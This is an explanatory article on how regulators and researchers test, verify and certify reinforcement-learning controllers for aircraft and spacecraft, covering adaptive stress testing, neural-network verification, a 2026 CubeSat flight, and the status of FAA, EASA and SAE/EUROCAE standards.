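US and European rules for airliners require any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this to mean that each such failure should occur, on average, no more than about once per billion flight hours. The figure comes from old accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

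Manufacturers demonstrate the reliability of hardware by combining the failure rates of independent parts, rather than by flying. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation does not work for two copies of the same software, because both contain the same mistakes.

Regulators instead look at how developers produced the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures into five classes, from catastrophic to no effect on safety, each with its own design assurance level. Level A, for catastrophic failures, is the strictest. Among other things, developers have to trace the code back to the requirements it fulfils.

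According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a designer cannot derive a neural network's weights from its requirements or show that the weights cover those requirements. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 weights, and no engineer could explain which requirement any one of them fulfils. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing may partly make up for this, first on the network and then on the whole system and aircraft.

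Hazard analysis provides another kind of evidence without needing a failure rate. In their 2022 paper, Hobbs and colleagues applied it to a proposed flight test in which a learned autopilot would bring one aircraft into formation with another. They mapped who or what controls each part of the system, then asked whether each command could be dangerous if it was given at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, lasted too long or too briefly, or was never given. For example, a turn to avoid a collision is dangerous if it starts too late or continues until the aircraft leaves the test range. The answers become safety requirements before anyone builds the system. The method depends on the analysts' ability to imagine what could go wrong.

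### Searching for failures

Random testing can leave large gaps. If a team picks ten starting altitudes at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that none falls in the lowest tenth of the range. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this by dividing the range into ten equally likely intervals and taking one altitude from each.

Raz, Nolan and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, used this method on a policy that controls a simulated high-speed vehicle during an emergency descent. They varied the vehicle's altitude, speed and flight path angle to find the disturbances the policy could tolerate. They also used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a network's decision, and found that altitude had the most influence, so an error in measured altitude would be worth testing next. Finally, they compared the policy's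 path with one calculated by conventional optimal control and found that the two were close but not identical.

Even well-spread samples are unlikely to include a failure that requires a particular sequence of events. If one simulated flight in a million ends in a crash, a team must run about three million random flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences deliberately. As Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it, the search is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The controller under test stays fixed, while a second learner chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

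$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is how likely that disturbance is in state $s_t$. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence has the highest sum. The second learner typically receives a bonus for causing a failure and a penalty for ending a run without one. The penalty grows with the vehicle's distance from failure, so near misses guide the search towards a crash.

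Suppose an aircraft misses the runway if the gusts over three seconds add up to 6 metres per second. The gusts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. One gust of 6 followed by two seconds of calm air would cause a failure, and so would three gusts of 2. The second sequence is about 160,000 times as likely, but a human tester who thought only of violent gusts would overlook it.

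Lee's team used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. An extended version searches for situations where one system fails and another does not, which is useful after retraining, when a new policy may have lost an ability that the old one had.

The search treats the controller as a black box, so it can test a large network or an entire flight computer. The computing time it needs depends mainly on how long each simulated flight takes and how many disturbances the learner has to choose. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied it to the computer system that predicts an aircraft's route. They found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. The search algorithm also matters. In *Adaptive Stress Testing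 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. It can only find failures that the simulator can produce, and it ranks them using the probabilities that engineers assigned to the disturbances. If the engineers underestimate how often a sensor freezes, the search will treat a frozen sensor as an unlikely cause and may test other causes instead.

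### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Many networks consist of neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such networks are simple enough to analyse exactly, at least when they have few neurons.

Suppose a network receives a pointing error $e$ between −1 and 1 degree. One neuron computes $\max(0,e)$ and another computes $\max(0,-e)$. The network outputs their sum, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper bounds gives 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But if the engineers consider positive and negative errors separately, one neuron outputs 0 in each case, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

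That proof needed two cases. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 192 neurons of this type, the same number as in the hidden layers of InnoCube's network, could have up to $2^{192}$ cases, or about $6\times 10^{57}$. Verification programs can rule out huge groups of cases at once, but they still cannot solve the hardest problems.

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used the program Reluplex to prove properties of an experimental version made of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One property was that a network would not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice while another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later programs can handle much larger networks, especially if the range of inputs is small.

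A learned controller is hard to prove safe mainly because the proof must cover a whole flight. Each command changes the next input, so a proof about a single command is not enough, and the proof has to follow the network and the vehicle together through every step. Network size is a lesser difficulty, and would not by itself rule out a proof for most learned controllers. According to Hobbs and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft, these networks typically have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons each, or 64 to 3,072 neurons in total.

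At each step, the program calculates a range that contains every state the vehicle could be in. It usually has to round this range up to keep the calculation manageable. If rounding makes the range 10 per cent wider at each step, it will be 2.6 times as wide as it should be after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 times as wide after 100. The range then includes crashes that could never happen, and the proof fails even if the policy is safe.

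Shrinking a network first can make it easier to verify. Lu and colleagues describe a study that compressed a policy for approaching another spacecraft and tested formal verification on a workstation. They warn against confusing a property of the network with a property of the complete spacecraft. For instance, even if a proof showed that the network always commands braking near a space station, the spacecraft could still fail to brake if the thruster valve stuck.

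### Adding real components in stages

Simulated tests and proofs can both be wrong about the vehicle, so engineers gradually replace simulated components with real ones. Hobbs and colleagues set out the following stages for spacecraft:

1. A simple simulation, based on textbook equations, lets engineers run thousands of tests and look for failures cheaply.
2. A more detailed simulation includes effects such as the limits of the wheels and thrusters. Engineers check it against data from spacecraft.
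3. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the policy runs on the flight processor, while a simulator stands in for the rest of the spacecraft.
4. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components, such as reaction wheels, sensors and the board that controls them.
5. In robotic emulation, robot arms, drones or platforms floating on air imitate the spacecraft's motion.
6. The policy flies.

At every stage of testing, the policy's commands must affect what it observes next. Traditional tests of spacecraft software often replay recorded data. Such tests can show that the software runs fast enough and produces commands in the right format, but they cannot show what a bad command would do, because the recording does not change in response.

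Robotic emulation is particularly useful for testing cameras and a policy's resistance to noise. Engineers may scale 1,000 metres in space down to 1 metre in the laboratory, so a robot that strays by a centimetre represents a spacecraft 10 metres off course. A policy that works despite such errors can probably tolerate considerable noise in flight.

#### The CubeSat flight

In October 2026, Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, described taking a learned policy through most of these stages. The policy flew on a 6U CubeSat, a small satellite with the volume of six 10-centimetre cubes. Its task was to keep a sensor pointing in a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The policy chose the next direction for the satellite to point, and a conventional control system drove the reaction wheels to turn it.

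The team trained the network on a textbook-level model and ran thousands of tests on the same model, including adaptive stress tests. They continued in a more realistic simulator that modeled the actual satellite. They then ran ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a twin of the satellite's control board drove a set of reaction wheels. They skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the policy did not have to interpret sensor data such as camera images.

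The processor tests revealed two problems that had gone undetected in the simpler simulations. The network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, so the team reduced the rate. The calculation of those directions also contained an error. Ten tests were enough to find these faults, which would probably have affected every flight, but too few to establish a low failure rate.

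Hobbs and colleagues do not name any fault that the eight hardware tests caught. They had not yet run hardware tests with deliberately faulty sensors or wheels, so the results provide little evidence of how the policy would perform if one failed.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor within the required 30 degrees of its target until the Sun moved towards that part of the sky, then turned the sensor away. At about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement, but the sensor stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun throughout. As intended, avoiding the Sun took priority over pointing at the target. The satellite cannot meet both requirements when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, because any direction within 30 degrees of the target is then less than 45 degrees from the Sun.

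The network may not have avoided the Sun on its own. Hobbs and colleagues left out their analysis of the guardrails, the runtime checks that can change or replace the network's commands, because it was too long for the paper. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the guardrails intervened, or whether the network would have met the 45-degree limit without them.

The simulations matched the flight closely, with the satellite's simulated and real orientations usually within 5 degrees of each other. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they ran the simulations for this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. The simulators therefore reproduced one flight, which is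 weaker evidence for that conclusion than a successful prediction would have been.

The match was better than for InnoCube, whose network took nearly twice as long to settle in orbit as in simulation. One likely reason is that InnoCube's network drove its wheels directly, while the CubeSat's conventional control system handled any irregularities in its wheels.

#### The watchdog

BetterNet, the CubeSat team's performance monitor, is the statistical model mentioned earlier. It uses the network's internal signals to predict the chance of meeting both requirements. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the signals look unlike those in the simulations used to fit the model.

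On the flight data, the predicted chance of success began to fall at about 900 seconds. The outlier score stayed low, which suggests that the simulations had included similar situations.

A warning of almost six minutes would give a backup controller or an operator time to act. But this case was easy because the Sun's path is predictable, so a short calculation of its angle from the target could have given the same warning. A watchdog would be more valuable if it detected trouble that nobody had simulated. The outlier score is meant for such situations, but this flight did not test it on one.

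### How many learned policies have reached orbit

Few research teams get as far as a flight. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues sorted 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft by how their researchers had tested the policies:

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with many random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
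| Detailed simulation | 6 |
| Simple or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The last three rows contain the 189 papers (93 per cent) counted as simulation only, although the last row also includes "other cases". Each paper appears once, in the first row that applies, so a paper on a policy tested both on hardware and in simulation appears under hardware.

The papers in the first row cover two demonstrations, on InnoCube and Astrobee, but not the CubeSat flight. Lu and colleagues searched for literature available up to October 2026, the month Hobbs and colleagues described the flight. The flight appears to qualify as a third demonstration under the review's definition of a test in orbit, because the policy ran on board and used real measurements to decide where the satellite should point.

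Three demonstrations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and all three involved small vehicles performing tasks that left time to recover. A successful test on such a vehicle does little to reduce uncertainty about a lander. Lu and colleagues recommend that future tests include faulty sensors, broken actuators and changes of plan.

### Where aviation regulators stand

No regulator has yet completed a general process for approving a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The FAA's roadmap, first officially released in August 2024, sets out principles and research plans (FAA, 2024). It clearly distinguishes "learned AI", which is frozen before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service.

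The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for frozen systems, which do not learn during operation, but says engineers need new methods to show compliance. A manufacturer can record data in service, retrain the system and release an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The cost of that process limits how often the manufacturer can release updates.

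Nobody can approve each version of a system that changes during flight. The FAA says the safety case would have to cover the learning process, and treats this as a subject for research. A system might learn something false, or adapt in a way that makes it less safe than the version originally approved. The FAA suggests new regulations may be necessary, such as requirements for continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification.

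For now, the FAA wants developers to gain experience where failures matter less, including on experimental aircraft and small drones. It handles each project through documents tailored to it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

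The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards formal rules, publishing its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the public comment period had ended in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

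EASA's technical guidance is broader than its proposed rules. In June 2026 the agency opened a ten-week comment period on a draft concept paper that for the first time covers reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention. EASA has used its earlier concept papers in certification projects by attaching special conditions to individual approvals.

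EASA puts less emphasis on the distinction between frozen and still-learning systems in a recent summary of its approach, written for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) asks how operators will detect declining performance and changes in data after a system enters service, and warns that systems may be sensitive to updates. It does not set separate requirements for a system that learns in flight.

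The most detailed technical standard, a guide to developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, is still unfinished. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only systems that are trained by supervised learning and do not adapt in service, and it will exclude design assurance levels A and B, the two strictest.

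A reinforcement learning policy that moves an airliner's control surfaces would therefore fall outside the standard, both because it learned from rewards and because its failure could be catastrophic. Freezing the policy would not change either fact. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition.

Even the first edition of the standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft targeted for 31 December 2026. A separate report, targeted for 30 June 2027, will identify the gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning but won't set rules for closing them.

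Developers of uncrewed aircraft can use the runtime assurance standard, ASTM F3269, to keep the learned policy out of the most critical part of the safety case. If a monitor independently caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the policy could issue one dangerous command every million hours and the aircraft would still meet the one-in-a-billion target. Demonstrating that rate by testing the policy would take three million hours without a dangerous command, or a year of non-stop flying by about 340 aircraft. That is still a lot of flying, but it is far closer to what an airline fleet does.

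No regulator certifies a satellite's pointing controller the way the FAA certifies an airliner's autopilot, so InnoCube's team could fly a learned policy once the satellite's operators accepted the risk. Military and experimental aircraft are also less tightly regulated than passenger aircraft, which helps explain why learned policies have flown on a modified F-16 before reaching an airliner.
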